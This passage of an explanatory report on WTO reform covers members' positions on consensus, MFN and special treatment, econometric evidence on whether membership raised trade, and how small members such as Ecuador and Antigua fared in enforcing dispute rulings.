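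Smaller countries appear on both sides. Forty of the ACP Group's 64 members participate in the investment agreement, but in October 2026 the group circulated a paper insisting that plurilaterals stay within the WTO's mandate and that members not treat them as a fallback when consensus fails. Ungphakorn finds this inconsistent. However, these governments may like the investment agreement but fear the next one, which larger countries could write on a subject they choose. An ACP member that gave up its veto to get this agreement would have no veto over the next.

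The agreement on electronic commerce is also blocked, and its supporters have begun to organise it outside Annex 4. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) counts 67 participants. In October 2026 the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to act as depositary, the official who keeps a treaty's formal documents. The US argued that she lacked authority while members were blocking the agreement, and the European Union defended her. A few weeks earlier, India had circulated its own paper on safeguards for plurilaterals, which suggests it may be willing to discuss conditions for allowing them.

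### The American challenge to equal treatment

While other members argued over how to add agreements to the WTO, the United States began making deals outside it. President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2025 departed from the MFN rule by setting different rates for different countries. His administration then negotiated bilateral Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, in which partners promised to remove barriers to American exports. When it announced its annual report on foreign trade barriers, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2026) claimed that these commitments were eliminating long-standing barriers. This is the government's assessment of its own policy, and checking it will take several years of trade data.

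These agreements are close to pure specific reciprocity, because each partner bargains with the United States alone and gets only the treatment it has negotiated. Countries that haven't signed remain under pressure. According to Nation Thailand, the same annual report criticised Thailand for not signing an agreement with binding commitments on market distortions.

The United States has also attacked the MFN rule directly. In a paper to the WTO in December 2025, USTR (2025) wrote that the rule "prevents countries from optimizing their trade relationships". It argued that the founders expected economies to converge on open markets, and that since this hasn't happened, governments now need to treat different partners differently. The Senate Finance Committee (2025) published a letter to the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, objecting that Congress had written MFN principles into American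 law and that his office hadn't consulted Congress.

The United States' *US Further Perspective on WTO Reform* (2026), circulated on 20 March, calls for a "frank discussion" of the link between MFN and reciprocity, and describes reciprocity as a founding principle of the WTO in its own right. It raises a real difficulty, because a low-tariff country has little left to offer partners that have kept high tariffs as they grew rich. Beshkar and colleagues also estimate that the United States gave more than it received, measured by the terms of trade.

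Naidu records that the United States cites the Enabling Clause as a precedent for treating members differently. But that clause lets governments give poor countries better terms without asking for anything in return, while the current American proposal would let them give worse terms to countries that offer less. For a country with a tiny market, these are nearly opposite policies. In Bagwell and colleagues' simulation of the Uruguay Round, removing the MFN rule hurt the weakest economies most.

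The United States did more than any other country to build the most-favoured-nation (MFN) system, and it is now the main government asking whether to keep it. China defends MFN as the foundation of the WTO and points out that 72 per cent of world trade in goods still takes place on MFN terms. Britain wants to keep the core of the rule but is willing to discuss it.

### Who should still receive special treatment

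Special and differential treatment began as help for countries that had little to offer. According to the British government's submission, it is now available to more than 75 per cent of members, including some of the largest economies, because members classify themselves. In 2019 the United States proposed rules to stop richer members claiming it. Brazil, Singapore and South Korea then declared that they wouldn't seek special treatment in future negotiations. Shaw (2026), in testimony to the House Ways and Means Committee, attributes these declarations to American pressure.

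China made a similar decision in September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang said that it would not seek new special treatment in current and future WTO negotiations. China did not give up the provisions it has under existing agreements, although Shaw describes the announcement more broadly, as a decision to stop using special treatment while still calling itself a developing country. The decision matters because other governments can now negotiate new rules without expecting one of the world's two largest economies to claim an exemption.

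The main positions in the reform talks, listed below, come from Naidu's summary of members' submissions, except for India's position on food stocks, which Reuters reported.

| Member or group | Consensus and plurilaterals | Special treatment and development |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Willing members should be able to make agreements among themselves | Objective criteria for eligibility; a temporary step towards common rules |
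| European Union | "Responsible consensus", with opt-outs and a higher political cost for blocking | Targeted at specific needs and limited in time |
| India | Any departure from common rules needs consensus | A permanent solution on public food stocks |
| African Group | Keep consensus; mediation could help to break deadlocks | A treaty right; no forced graduation based on income |
| LDC Group | Keep consensus; include LDCs in setting the agenda | Preserve LDC provisions; longer transitions for countries leaving the group |

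The disagreement is narrower than the table might suggest. No submission challenged the basic provisions for LDCs, and the ACP Group welcomes countries that give up special treatment voluntarily, as long as this doesn't oblige others to follow. The hard cases are members in between, such as a middle-income country that depends on one commodity. An income test would class it as fairly rich, while the African Group would point to how quickly its export earnings could collapse.

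Both sides also have a reasonable argument about consensus. The African and ACP groups believe that it protects the smallest and poorest members from more powerful ones. The EU and Britain believe that treating consensus as unanimity has paralysed the organisation. A veto gives small members influence that they couldn't get from their markets, but it gives the same power to India and the United States, which can withstand much more pressure when they use it.

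### Yaoundé and the four-track talks

At the WTO's fourteenth Ministerial Conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026, ministers had to decide whether to extend a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads and streaming. Members had renewed the ban regularly since 1998. The United States wanted to make it permanent, while India and other developing countries worried about lost tariff revenue.

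Diplomats told Reuters, in *WTO Talks Near Deal on Reform Roadmap Amid US-India E-Commerce Deadlock* (2026), that India would accept two more years of the ban on e-commerce duties and that the United States might accept ten. There was talk of a four-year compromise, and a draft included support for developing countries worried about revenue, but ministers failed to agree and the ban lapsed on 30 March. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that by May, 60 members had agreed to ban such duties permanently among themselves through the e-commerce agreement.

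The conference also discussed wider reform but produced "no meaningful outcome" on it, in the words of Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). In June, members appointed ambassadors to lead talks on four tracks:

- decision-making, including consensus and plurilaterals
- foundational issues, such as the MFN rule
- development, including special treatment
- the level playing field, which covers subsidies and other unfair competition

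At a meeting on 23 October, members welcomed a shift towards more substantive discussions (WTO, 2026). They had considered proposals from China, India and Britain on decision-making, and from a wider group on the foundational issues, but still disagreed on whether to revisit the existing rules. In *WTO REFORM* (Trade β Blog, 2026), Ungphakorn suspects that the reports of progress mostly reflect the number of papers and meetings. He thinks delegates are keeping the discussion alive until politics at home allows them to compromise.

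Several small members complained in early October that the number of meetings was overstretching their delegations, and the chair of the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between conferences, promised to re-examine the timetable. The European Union has proposed a smaller steering body, which could save time, but the African Group fears that small groups with decision-making powers would favour large delegations. A country with little to trade could lose influence over which proposals come up for decision, even if it kept its veto.

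November was the "reform month", with meetings scheduled for the week of 9 November and for 16 November. Members planned to review the talks on 9 December, before the year's last General Council meeting, and are aiming for some result at the next Ministerial Conference in 2028. Ministers from the 21 Asia-Pacific economies in APEC, including the United States and China, also called for significant reform in November, as reported in TNOnline's *Na Apec, ministros defendem reforma da OMC e avanço da integração comercial*. Their call was general and commits none of them to a particular change.

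Members have made more progress on small technical questions. In Yaoundé they agreed on how to apply special treatment more effectively in the agreements on food safety and product standards, and in July they adopted a decision on technology transfer to LDCs. On 26 November, the Group of 90, made up of developing and least developed members, proposed two priorities for the next stage, according to the WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026): simpler procedures for developing countries that restrict imports during balance-of-payments difficulties, and more flexibility for LDCs in valuing goods at customs. Many members welcomed the approach and agreed to continue in the new year. These requests would require the large traders to give up very little, which probably explains why they are easier to discuss than farm subsidies or the future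 of MFN.

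## Statistical studies of what membership did for trade

Economists have tried since the early 2000s to measure how much trade WTO membership creates. Their estimates range from no effect to more than a doubling of trade, and much of the disagreement is about whom to compare members with.

### Predicting trade from size and distance

World trade grew greatly under the GATT, but so did the world economy, and many members had large economies or were close neighbours that would have traded heavily anyway. Economists try to separate the effect of membership from these other influences with the gravity equation, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and their policies.

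The economist Andrew Rose started the dispute with this equation. The version that Rose (2003), in *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?*, estimated has many terms, but the main ones are:

ln(trade) = constant + 0.92 × ln(GDP₁ × GDP₂) − 1.12 × ln(distance) + γ × M

GDP is a country's annual output and ln is the natural logarithm. With these figures, doubling the distance between two countries cuts their trade by about 54 per cent. Other terms account for factors such as a common language, a land border or a colonial past.

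M is 1 if both countries are members and 0 if not, so γ measures the effect of membership. Suppose the other terms predict that two outsiders will trade $100 million a year, while an otherwise identical pair of members trades $123 million. Then γ is 0.21, because e^0.21 is about 1.23. A separate term covers pairs in which only one country is a member.

Rose's data covered 178 countries and territories from 1948 to 1999. In his main estimate, two members traded about 4 per cent less with each other than two outsiders did, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. When he did not control for the countries' size and the distance between them, members appeared to trade about three and a half times as much as outsiders, so those two factors accounted for nearly all of the apparent benefit.

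He then varied the method and the sample. Of his 80 estimates of γ, 39 were negative, and the average corresponded to about 5 per cent more trade. The American Economic Review published a shorter version of the paper in 2004.

Rose called the result "an interesting mystery" and warned against concluding that the GATT had failed to increase trade. He suggested that the GATT had seldom forced developing members to lower their barriers, and that members often gave outsiders MFN treatment without having to. If the GATT raised trade for members and outsiders alike, comparing the two groups would show no effect. Nobody can test this directly, because there are no data for a world without the GATT.

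### Counting everyone who had GATT rights

Many of the countries Rose counted as outsiders took part in the GATT without being formal members. Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz point out in *Institutions in International Relations* (2007) that most members with colonies applied the GATT to them. Newly independent states could go on giving and receiving MFN treatment for years before deciding whether to join. Other countries, such as Japan before 1955, had provisional arrangements.

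A made-up example shows how much this misclassification could matter. Suppose countries with GATT rights trade 143 units with each other and countries without them trade 100. If four-fifths of the countries classed as outsiders actually have GATT rights, the comparison group averages about 134 units, and members seem to trade only 6 per cent more.

Goldstein and her colleagues found a similar gap in data on 161 countries from 1946 to 2004. They compared each pair of countries' trade at different times, so that lasting influences such as distance couldn't affect the result. When they counted only formal members, they estimated that membership raised trade by about 7 per cent. When they also counted countries that had GATT rights without being formal members, the estimate rose to 43 per cent.

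The estimated effect of membership on trade fell from 136 per cent before the Annecy Round of 1949 to 26 per cent after the Kennedy Round and about 11 per cent by 2000. Rose's own estimates for single years show a similar decline. Members traded about 80 per cent more than outsiders in 1950 and no more in 1970. The early GATT had few members, and countries outside it kept high barriers. Western Europe's recovery from the war may also explain part of the early figure, since many of the recovering countries were members.

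Estimates for the years after 1995 are less reliable because few non-members were left to compare with members. These were mainly some Middle Eastern states, formerly communist countries and very small states, and they differed from members in many other ways.

### Whether the gains went to the large traders

The average could hide large differences between members. In *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly But Unevenly*, Subramanian and Wei (2003) found that membership increased industrial countries' imports by an amount equal to about 44 per cent of world trade. Most developing members saw no similar increase, although those that joined after the Uruguay Round did better. According to Bagwell and Staiger, two later studies confirmed that the gains went mainly to large developed countries.

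Gowa and Kim (2005), in *An Exclusive Country Club*, used trade data from before and after the Second World War and found an even narrower distribution, with a large effect only on trade between five members, as Goldstein and colleagues quote them: Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the United States. They also found that the trade blocs of the 1930s, such as the Commonwealth bloc, continued to increase trade after 1945, which they attribute to the way governments bargained in GATT rounds. That would make sense under the principal supplier rule, because Britain would negotiate its duty on a product with Canada if an old preference had already made Canada its main supplier.

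In the working paper *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, Campos, Larch and colleagues (2025) used trade data from 1948 to 2019 and found that the effect of membership was concentrated in trade involving at least one developing country. Trade between rich countries changed little. The table compares their results with those of two other studies that reported effects by pairs of countries.

| Study | Two rich countries | One rich, one developing | Two developing countries |
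|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | +60% | Not reported separately | −19% |
| Goldstein and colleagues | +71% | +45% | +33% |
| Campos and colleagues | No clear effect | Positive | Positive |

The findings on rich countries probably conflict partly because the studies' data start in different years. Comparing each pair of countries with itself over time can't show the effect of membership on a pair whose status never changes. Goldstein and colleagues therefore collected figures for 1946 and 1947, before the first members joined. Campos and colleagues use data that start in 1948, after those members had joined, so their method can't detect how membership affected trade between the United States and Britain, for example. They also control separately for membership of the European Union, which may absorb some of the growth in trade among rich countries.

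The estimates for developing countries are harder to reconcile. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that their results are less pessimistic than others because they used different data and a corrected list of participants. Subramanian and Wei also treated trade agreements as mutually exclusive, so their estimate of the GATT effect left out pairs of countries with a free trade agreement or a one-way preference. Goldstein and colleagues tested this assumption and rejected it, because in their data the GATT raised trade at least as much between countries that already had a closer agreement as between countries without one.

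None of this is strong evidence about the smallest members. Goldstein and colleagues left out countries with fewer than a million people, including Tonga, because their figures were often missing or doubtful. When they included every country with data, the estimated effect on trade between developing countries rose from 33 to 55 per cent. That is mildly encouraging for small states, but it depends on data they had considered too doubtful for their main analysis. Rose's sample also omits many small, poor countries because they had no GDP data.

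### Comparing imports with sales at home

Most early studies used data only on trade between countries and left out what firms sold in their own country. This omission can hide the effect of a tariff cut that applies to all foreign suppliers.

Suppose a country buys 80 shirts from its own factories and 10 from each of two foreign countries. It joins the WTO, cuts its duty for everyone, and then buys 60 at home and 20 from each foreign country. Comparing the two foreign suppliers with each other doesn't reveal the change, because both doubled their sales, but comparing them with home suppliers does, because each one's sales rose from an eighth of home sales to a third.

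Leaving out home sales became a bigger problem as methods improved in other respects. Economists now usually give each country two constants for every year, one as an exporter and one as an importer. These constants capture changes such as a recession, but when the data exclude home sales, they also capture much of the effect of a country's general opening to foreign goods.

In *On the Effects of GATT/WTO Membership on Trade* (2019), Larch, Monteiro and colleagues included domestic sales alongside international trade. In the version published in 2025, which covers 186 countries from 1980 to 2016, they estimated that membership raised trade between members by 139 per cent and trade between members and non-members by 72 per cent.

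These figures may include growth that the WTO didn't cause. If cheaper shipping makes foreign goods more competitive with home-made ones everywhere, a study that compares domestic and foreign trade could count some of the change as an effect of membership. Campos and colleagues therefore estimate the effect twice, getting 38 per cent when they remove any general shift from domestic to foreign trade in each year and 54 per cent when they leave it in. The lower estimate probably removes too much, because the tariff cuts negotiated in GATT rounds helped cause the shift.

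The choice matters even more in the manufacturing data from Larch and colleagues, where the higher estimate is about 80 per cent and the lower one is 23 per cent, with a margin of error that includes zero. The 139 per cent figure therefore seems a poor guide to what a typical member gains. It probably also reflects who joined after 1980. By then most of the largest traders were members, and later entrants such as China were changing much else about their economies.

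Campos and colleagues also combined 2,547 estimates from 71 earlier papers. On average, two members traded 23 per cent more, and a member and a non-member traded 14 per cent more. They found no clear sign that journals had favoured particular results, perhaps because the dispute began with a finding of no effect and readers were interested in results on both sides.

From these estimates they calculated how common choices of method change the result. A study that followed all their recommended practices would find an effect of about 54 per cent. Leaving domestic sales out of the data would lower this to about 8 per cent, while taking the logarithm of trade would raise it to about 95 per cent. Taking the logarithm excludes pairs of countries that trade nothing, because zero has no logarithm, and it handles large differences in the size of trade flows badly.

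The estimates also depend on the comparison group. The figures of 38 and 54 per cent compare pairs of members with all other pairs, including those with only one member. When Campos and colleagues used the same data to compare pairs of members only with pairs of non-members, the estimates rose to 73 and 103 per cent.

Better methods haven't ended the disagreement. Esteve-Pérez, Gil-Pareja and Llorca-Vivero (2019), in *Does the GATT/WTO promote trade?*, applied Campos and colleagues' recommended estimator to a large dataset and, like Rose, found that joining had no positive effect. The evidence still favours a positive average effect, because the main reasons some studies find none are now fairly well understood. An effect of around 40 or 50 per cent seems more plausible than either extreme, but it averages over countries that joined at very different times and on very different terms.

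A member's trade and income don't necessarily rise together. Felbermayr, Larch and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Heterogeneous Trade and Welfare Effects of GATT/WTO Membership* that membership had a large average effect on manufacturing trade, though the effect varied between members. In a 2020 version of the paper, Felbermayr and colleagues calculated that a member whose trade didn't grow could still gain if its terms of trade improved.

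### Countries that had to reform to join

The commitment theory holds that treaties help governments resist lobbies at home. If so, countries that had to promise reforms should gain more from joining than countries that promised little. Researchers can compare the two groups because many former colonies, unlike other applicants, joined without negotiating.

Man-Keung Tang and Shang-Jin Wei made this kind of comparison for growth and investment instead of trade in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally* (2009). They found that joining tended to raise income, but only in countries that went through a demanding accession. The commitments helped most where governance was poor.

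Membership alone didn't guarantee lower barriers. NBER's *Does the World Trade Organization Actually Promote World Trade?* summarises another study by Rose, in which none of 64 measures of trade policy was strongly and consistently linked to membership, apart from a general index of economic freedom. Mexico's tariffs averaged 6.4 per cent of the value of its imports when it joined in 1986, and 7.1 per cent five years later. This measure leaves out quotas and import licences, so Mexico may have opened up more than these figures show. But the GATT repeatedly admitted fairly closed economies and let them stay closed for a long time.

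The main objection to Tang and Wei's test is that countries didn't enter the two groups by chance. Many that joined easily were poor, newly independent states in the 1960s, while many that faced demanding terms were formerly communist countries in the 1990s and later. A country recovering from the collapse of central planning could grow quickly whether or not it joined the WTO. A government already determined to reform was also more likely to accept strict terms, and its economy might have grown as much without them.

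Tang and Wei tried to correct for this kind of selection, but they could only adjust for measurable differences, and a government's determination is hard to measure. Their result is reasonable support for the commitment theory. It is weaker evidence that other members' concessions caused the growth, because reforms can help an economy even when other countries give nothing in return.

### What one-way preferences did

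Rose estimated that rich countries' one-way preferences, known as the Generalized System of Preferences, raised trade by 136 per cent, which made them look far more effective than the GATT. Goldstein and colleagues found that the same preferences lowered trade by about 10 per cent.

Differences in the data probably explain the gap better. Rose used United Nations booklets for just three years, 1974, 1979 and 1984, to identify which countries received preferences. Goldstein and colleagues recorded which country gave preferences to which, and in what years. They did find that one-way preferences raised trade by about 41 per cent between countries that shared no other trade agreement, not even the GATT. So a preference may help a country that would otherwise face full tariffs but add little for one that already gets MFN treatment.

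The design of the schemes also limits what they can do. Sykes and Grossman (2005), in *European Communities*, describe an American rule that removed a country's preference on a product once its annual sales passed a limit, $115 million at the time, or reached half of all American imports of that product. The president could waive the rule, and the least developed countries were exempt. The rule gave other exporters near the limit good reason to hesitate before expanding production.

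The preference schemes also involved some reciprocity. The United States suspended some of Argentina's benefits in 1997 in a dispute over intellectual property, and it restored some of Pakistan's in return for help against terrorism. The concessions expected in return were on other subjects, and the country giving the preference decided whether they were enough.

Preferences could even discourage a developing country from opening its own market. If its exporters already enter the American market at a low tariff, they have little reason to press their own government to cut tariffs in exchange for better access, but losing the preference would give them one. Çağlar Özden and Eric Reinhardt tested this in *The Perversity of Preferences* (2005), using data on 154 developing countries from 1976 to 2000. Countries that the United States removed from its preference scheme later adopted more liberal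 trade policies than those that stayed in it.

But the United States didn't remove countries at random. It dropped Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia after they had become highly successful exporters, and such countries may already have been open or becoming more so. Losing a preference can hardly explain why Hong Kong and Singapore charge no tariffs. In other cases the United States suspended benefits because of how a government treated workers, and a later change of government could have altered both labour and trade policy.

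Özden and Reinhardt corrected for such differences as far as they could. A sharper test would compare countries just above and just below a fixed income limit, since they would be alike in most other ways. But American law required the removal of "high income" countries without defining the term, so it set no such limit. Özden and Reinhardt's finding is a good reason to doubt that preferences encourage reform, but it doesn't justify withdrawing preferences from a poor country in the hope that it will liberalise.

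### Separating reciprocity from membership

Most of these studies code membership as yes or no. They count a country that cut its tariffs deeply in return for concessions the same as one that cut nothing, so the estimated effect combines the benefits of other members' tariff cuts with those of the country's own.

The colonies and newly independent states in the study by Goldstein and colleagues are more informative, because many had GATT rights without having bargained over tariffs themselves. Trade between two of them was 56 per cent higher than trade between outsiders. A state can apparently gain from equal treatment without cutting its own tariffs in return. These estimates compare having GATT rights with having none, so they don't refute the prediction that a member that keeps its own tariffs gains nothing from other members' reciprocal cuts.

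In a 2005 version of their paper, Subramanian and Wei found that trade grew strongly in the industrial countries, which had negotiated most actively. Trade between two countries grew more when both had liberalised than when only one had. Trade did not increase in sectors that governments had left out of liberalisation.

This result is consistent with the idea that a country's gains depend on its own concessions, but two tariff cuts should create more trade than one even if the governments made them for unrelated reasons. To isolate the effect of reciprocity, a study would have to compare cuts that governments exchanged with similar cuts that they made alone. It would also have to estimate how many of the exchanged cuts would have happened anyway, which is difficult because governments don't record which concessions they would have made without getting any in return.

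The increase in trade with non-members doesn't fit the simplest model of reciprocity, in which a balanced bargain under the MFN rule leaves a non-member's trade unchanged. Perhaps the bargains weren't balanced, or members also cut some tariffs on their own. The estimates can't show whether either explanation is right, because the method Campos and colleagues use can't separate a member's exports to a non-member from its imports from one.

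Article XXXV, which lets a member refuse to apply the GATT to a newcomer, provides a small test of the effect of withholding equal treatment. Goldstein and colleagues found that trade fell by about 75 per cent when both countries refused. Such cases were rare and usually involved serious political conflict, which would have reduced trade anyway. When only one side refused, trade appeared to rise by 30 per cent, a result they considered implausible. The apparent rise came from Japan, whose exports flourished even though fourteen members had refused to apply the GATT to it in 1955. When Japan was excluded from the data, a refusal by one side had no detectable effect.

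## Whether small members can enforce the bargain in disputes

A tariff cut helps a small exporter only as long as the importing government keeps its promise. If it doesn't, the WTO leaves enforcement to the injured member, which may withdraw concessions of its own. This deters a breach only if losing those concessions would hurt the other side.

### From a ruling to retaliation

A member that believes another has broken the rules must first hold consultations with it. If these fail, a panel hears the case, and either side may appeal. The Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, adopts the ruling unless all the members present oppose it. The loser then gets a "reasonable period of time" to comply, and a second panel can decide whether it has.

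If the loser hasn't complied with the ruling and the two sides can't agree on compensation, the winner can ask for permission to suspend concessions, for example by raising duties on the loser's goods above its bound rates. The loser can ask arbitrators to check that the amount is equivalent to the harm. *The WTO and GATT* points out that this applies the same rule of reciprocity to unlawful breaches as to lawful renegotiations.

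The United States had until 14 January 2023 to correct its duties on Spanish olives. A panel found that it had not done so, and an arbitrator set the EU's retaliation at $13.64 million a year, according to Third World Network. The EU had asked for about $30 million. The WTO imposes no fine, and winners normally get nothing for the trade they lost during the case.

The EU can put an extra duty on a few American products without much harm to itself. In a small country, local buyers would pay nearly all of such a duty. Antigua and Barbuda, with about 80,000 people, made this argument in its dispute over gambling. WTO's *United States* (2007), the arbitrators' decision, records that Antigua bought about $180 million a year from the United States, less than 0.02 per cent of American exports. Stopping all of that trade would have had almost no effect on the United States, but it would have cut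 off nearly half of Antigua's imports.

WTO rules offer a way around this, called cross-retaliation. A country that wins a dispute should first suspend concessions in the sector where the breach occurred. If that isn't "practicable or effective", it may turn to other sectors under the same agreement, and if the circumstances are serious enough, to another agreement. A country that wins a case about goods or services can then stop protecting the loser's patents or copyrights. Rich countries originally wanted cross-retaliation so that they could threaten the exports of countries that violated patents, as the law professor Frederick Abbott explained in Intellectual Property Watch's *Panel WTO Cross Retaliation Could Bring Compliance But Political Pressure High* (2008).

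### Ecuador and the banana dispute

The EU used quotas and import licences to favour bananas from former European colonies. Ecuador, the world's largest banana exporter, challenged this together with Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and the United States, and they won in 1997. The EU introduced a new system in January 1999, which a second panel also found unlawful.

Ecuador then asked to suspend concessions worth $450 million. It put the full damage to its economy at $1 billion, but the arbitrators wouldn't consider that figure because Ecuador had left it out of its formal request, as the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2000* (2002) records. They set the amount at $201.6 million a year. Ecuador could restrict European wholesalers and raise duties on European consumer goods, but not on the machinery and raw materials its own industries needed. If these measures fell short of the total, it could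 suspend some intellectual property rights, including those in sound recordings and industrial designs.

Ecuador received its authorisation in May 2000 and never used it. In 2001 the EU promised to replace the quotas with a simple tariff by 2006. Ecuador may have benefited mainly from American pressure rather than from its own threat to intellectual property, because the EU made a nearly identical agreement with the United States. In April 1999 the United States had won the right to suspend $191.4 million in concessions, and it retaliated with 100 per cent duties on selected European goods, according to the European Commission's *European Communities Import Regime Bananas*.

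The agreement didn't end the dispute. Smith's *Compliance Bargaining in the WTO* distinguishes bargaining over an agreement's original terms from later bargaining over compliance, and Ecuador had to do a lot of the latter. It had leverage unrelated to its market, because the EU needed a waiver from WTO members to keep giving preferences to its former colonies. The waiver they granted in 2001 let banana exporters take the EU's planned tariff to arbitration, and arbitrators rejected two EU proposals in 2005. The EU then set a tariff of €176 a tonne, and Ecuador won another ruling in 2008. Ecuador had first complained in 1996, but the EU didn't agree until December 2009 to cut the tariff in stages to €114.

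### Antigua and the gambling dispute

Antigua had built an online gambling industry to reduce its dependence on tourism. It complained in 2003 that American laws kept its firms out of a market that the United States had promised to open. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict gambling to protect public morals, but found that the United States hadn't shown it applied its ban on remote betting on horse races to American firms as well as foreign ones. The United States missed its deadline of 3 April 2006 to comply, and a compliance panel ruled against it in 2007.

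Antigua claimed $3.443 billion a year. USTR's *Statement Internet Gambling* objects that this was more than three times the size of Antigua's economy. Antigua assumed that the United States would have complied with its obligations by opening its whole online gambling market. The arbitrators assumed that it would have opened only horse-race betting, and one of them wrote a separate opinion on that choice.

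The arbitrators took 11 per cent of two estimates of Antigua's lost gambling revenue as racing's share, which gave about $18 million and $14 million a year. Allowing for growth in American betting raised these to $23 million and $18 million. The arbitrators rounded the average, $20.5 million, up to $21 million, or 0.6 per cent of Antigua's claim.

Antigua bought about $100 million of services a year from the United States, so in principle it could have retaliated entirely in services. But its main service imports were transport, travel and insurance, and restricting them could have hurt its tourist industry. The arbitrators accepted that such restrictions would do Antigua more harm than good and let it suspend intellectual property obligations instead.

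WTO members formally authorised Antigua to suspend American intellectual property rights in January 2013. Antigua rejected the American claim that using this right would be piracy, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO Antigua To Retaliate Against US By Suspending IP Rights Protection* (2013). It had still not acted by June 2014. About twelve years after the original ruling, Infojustice reported that Antigua planned to suspend American copyrights by the end of the year if the United States didn't comply. The March 2026 version of USTR's case page, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, still lists the dispute as "Pending".

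| Dispute | Claimed per year | Awarded per year | Did the winner retaliate? | What the winner received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States against EU, bananas | $520 million | $191.4 million | Yes | A promise in 2001 to end the quotas |
| Ecuador against EU, bananas | $450 million | $201.6 million | No | The same promise, and a lower tariff from 2009 |
| Antigua against United States, gambling | $3,443 million | $21 million | No | No known settlement |

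### Why suspending copyright is harder than it looks

Suspending copyright should suit a small country, since its consumers get cheaper films and software while a powerful foreign industry loses income. But to reach its limit of $21 million a year, Antigua would need to use about $260 worth of copyrighted material for each of its 80,000 residents. It couldn't easily sell copies abroad, because other countries would still protect the American owners. It would also have to value each copy and keep the total under the limit. Wohl, a US government trade analyst, concludes in *The Antigua-United States* that suspending these rights may give small countries more leverage but could be difficult and costly to manage.

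Brazil had more success in a dispute over American cotton subsidies. In 2009 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate, including against intellectual property if the total rose above a certain level. Brazil published a list of goods that would face higher duties and began preparing measures on patents and copyrights. The United States then agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and paid another $300 million in 2014 to settle the case. Other cotton exporters, including poor countries in West Africa, received none of the money. Brazil also had a large market to back its threat, so its success is weak evidence of what Antigua could achieve.

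### Whether the power to retaliate decides disputes

These cases could be unusual. Bown (2004), in *On the Economic Success of GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement*, examined a larger set of disputes from 1973 to 1998 and measured success by how far the losing government opened its market. Losing governments opened their markets more when the complainant bought a larger share of their exports and could therefore hurt them more by retaliating.

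This sample leaves out complaints that countries never brought. In *Participation in WTO Dispute Settlement* (2005), Bown found that exporters were less likely to join a case if they couldn't retaliate, were poor or small, or depended on the other side for aid. If weak countries litigate only when they have an especially strong case, comparing the disputes that occur could understate how much power matters.

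*Power Plays and Capacity Constraints* (Guzman and Simmons 2005) offers a different explanation. It finds little sign that poor countries avoid suing powerful opponents. Poor complainants concentrated on countries with large markets, which makes sense if they can afford only a few cases and want each to be worth the cost. On this account, help with legal fees would benefit them more than a stronger right to retaliate. Both problems could exist at once, since a country that can afford lawyers may win a ruling and still be unable to make the loser obey it.

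A small member that wins a dispute may still gain little trade. Chaudoin, Kucik and Pelc (2016), in *Do WTO Disputes Actually Increase Trade?*, found that disputes did not generally raise the losing country's imports of the products concerned. A government can remove the unlawful measure and protect the industry in another way.

Governments that lose disputes sometimes comply even when the winner can't hurt them. Peru won a case in 2002 against an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, and the EU changed the rule the next year. A government that often sues others has reason to comply, because its own opponents could cite its defiance. A ruling also helps officials and importers in the losing country who already wanted the change. These motives seem strongest when compliance is easy. Letting Peru use the name required little of the EU, while opening the American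 gambling market would have meant overriding laws that many voters and politicians supported.

### Selling the right to retaliate, or sharing it

In 2002, Mexico proposed that a member that wins a dispute but cannot use its right to retaliate should be allowed to sell that right to another member. Antigua, for example, could sell a large importer the right to raise duties on American goods. The buyer would gain if those duties pushed down the price of its imports, and Antigua would get cash.

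Bagwell, Mavroidis and Staiger (2007) analysed such sales in *Auctioning Countermeasures in the WTO* and found that the auction may attract no bids. If Brazil bought the right to retaliate and imported less American wheat, the wheat would become cheaper for other importers too. Each importer would therefore prefer that another buy the right, even if all of them would benefit from owning it. In their model, if the offending country may also bid, it always wins and cancels the right, so the auction never fails and no new trade barrier goes up.

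Selling the right to retaliate is the most promising of the proposals for a winner with a tiny market, because the winner gets money without raising prices for its own consumers. But the loser keeps its unlawful measure, and the sum may be small. A buyer other than the loser might also worry about angering the United States over a dispute that wasn't its own. Members never adopted the idea.

The other approach is for many members to retaliate together. Brazil and Uruguay proposed this in the 1960s, after Uruguay's complaint about hundreds of barriers to its farm exports had achieved little. A Brazilian delegate compared retaliation by one developing country to a mosquito bite. Other governments objected that nobody could know in advance what the collective measures would be. Under the compromise text, members would only "consider" what to do. The African Group revived the idea in 2002.

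Collective retaliation would give a small country that wins a dispute a credible threat if large economies took part. But each participant would harm its own economy by raising trade barriers and risk a quarrel with the offender, while all members would benefit from better compliance. Governments would therefore be tempted to leave retaliation to others, as with any public good. The amount of retaliation is also limited. If all members together could withdraw only $21 million in concessions, the effect on the United States would be negligible, and a larger sum would go beyond restoring the balance and become a punishment.

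### When a partner takes back a commitment lawfully

When a government renegotiates a tariff binding under Article XXVIII, it must consult suppliers with a "substantial interest", which usually means at least 10 per cent of the product's imports. In the bicycle example, D supplies 15 per cent of A's imports and would probably qualify. A Uruguay Round rule goes further and gives full negotiating rights to the exporter that depends most on the trade, measured as a share of its total exports. If that exporter is D, it can negotiate even though B sells four times as many bicycles to A.

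If the talks fail, though, D may withdraw only concessions that it "initially negotiated" with A. A country that joined the GATT through its former ruler and never bargained with A may have none to withdraw. Any withdrawal must also apply to all members, so D would raise duties on goods from countries that had done nothing wrong. Even in the GATT years, governments seldom retaliated in this way, partly because they feared setting off a chain of withdrawals.

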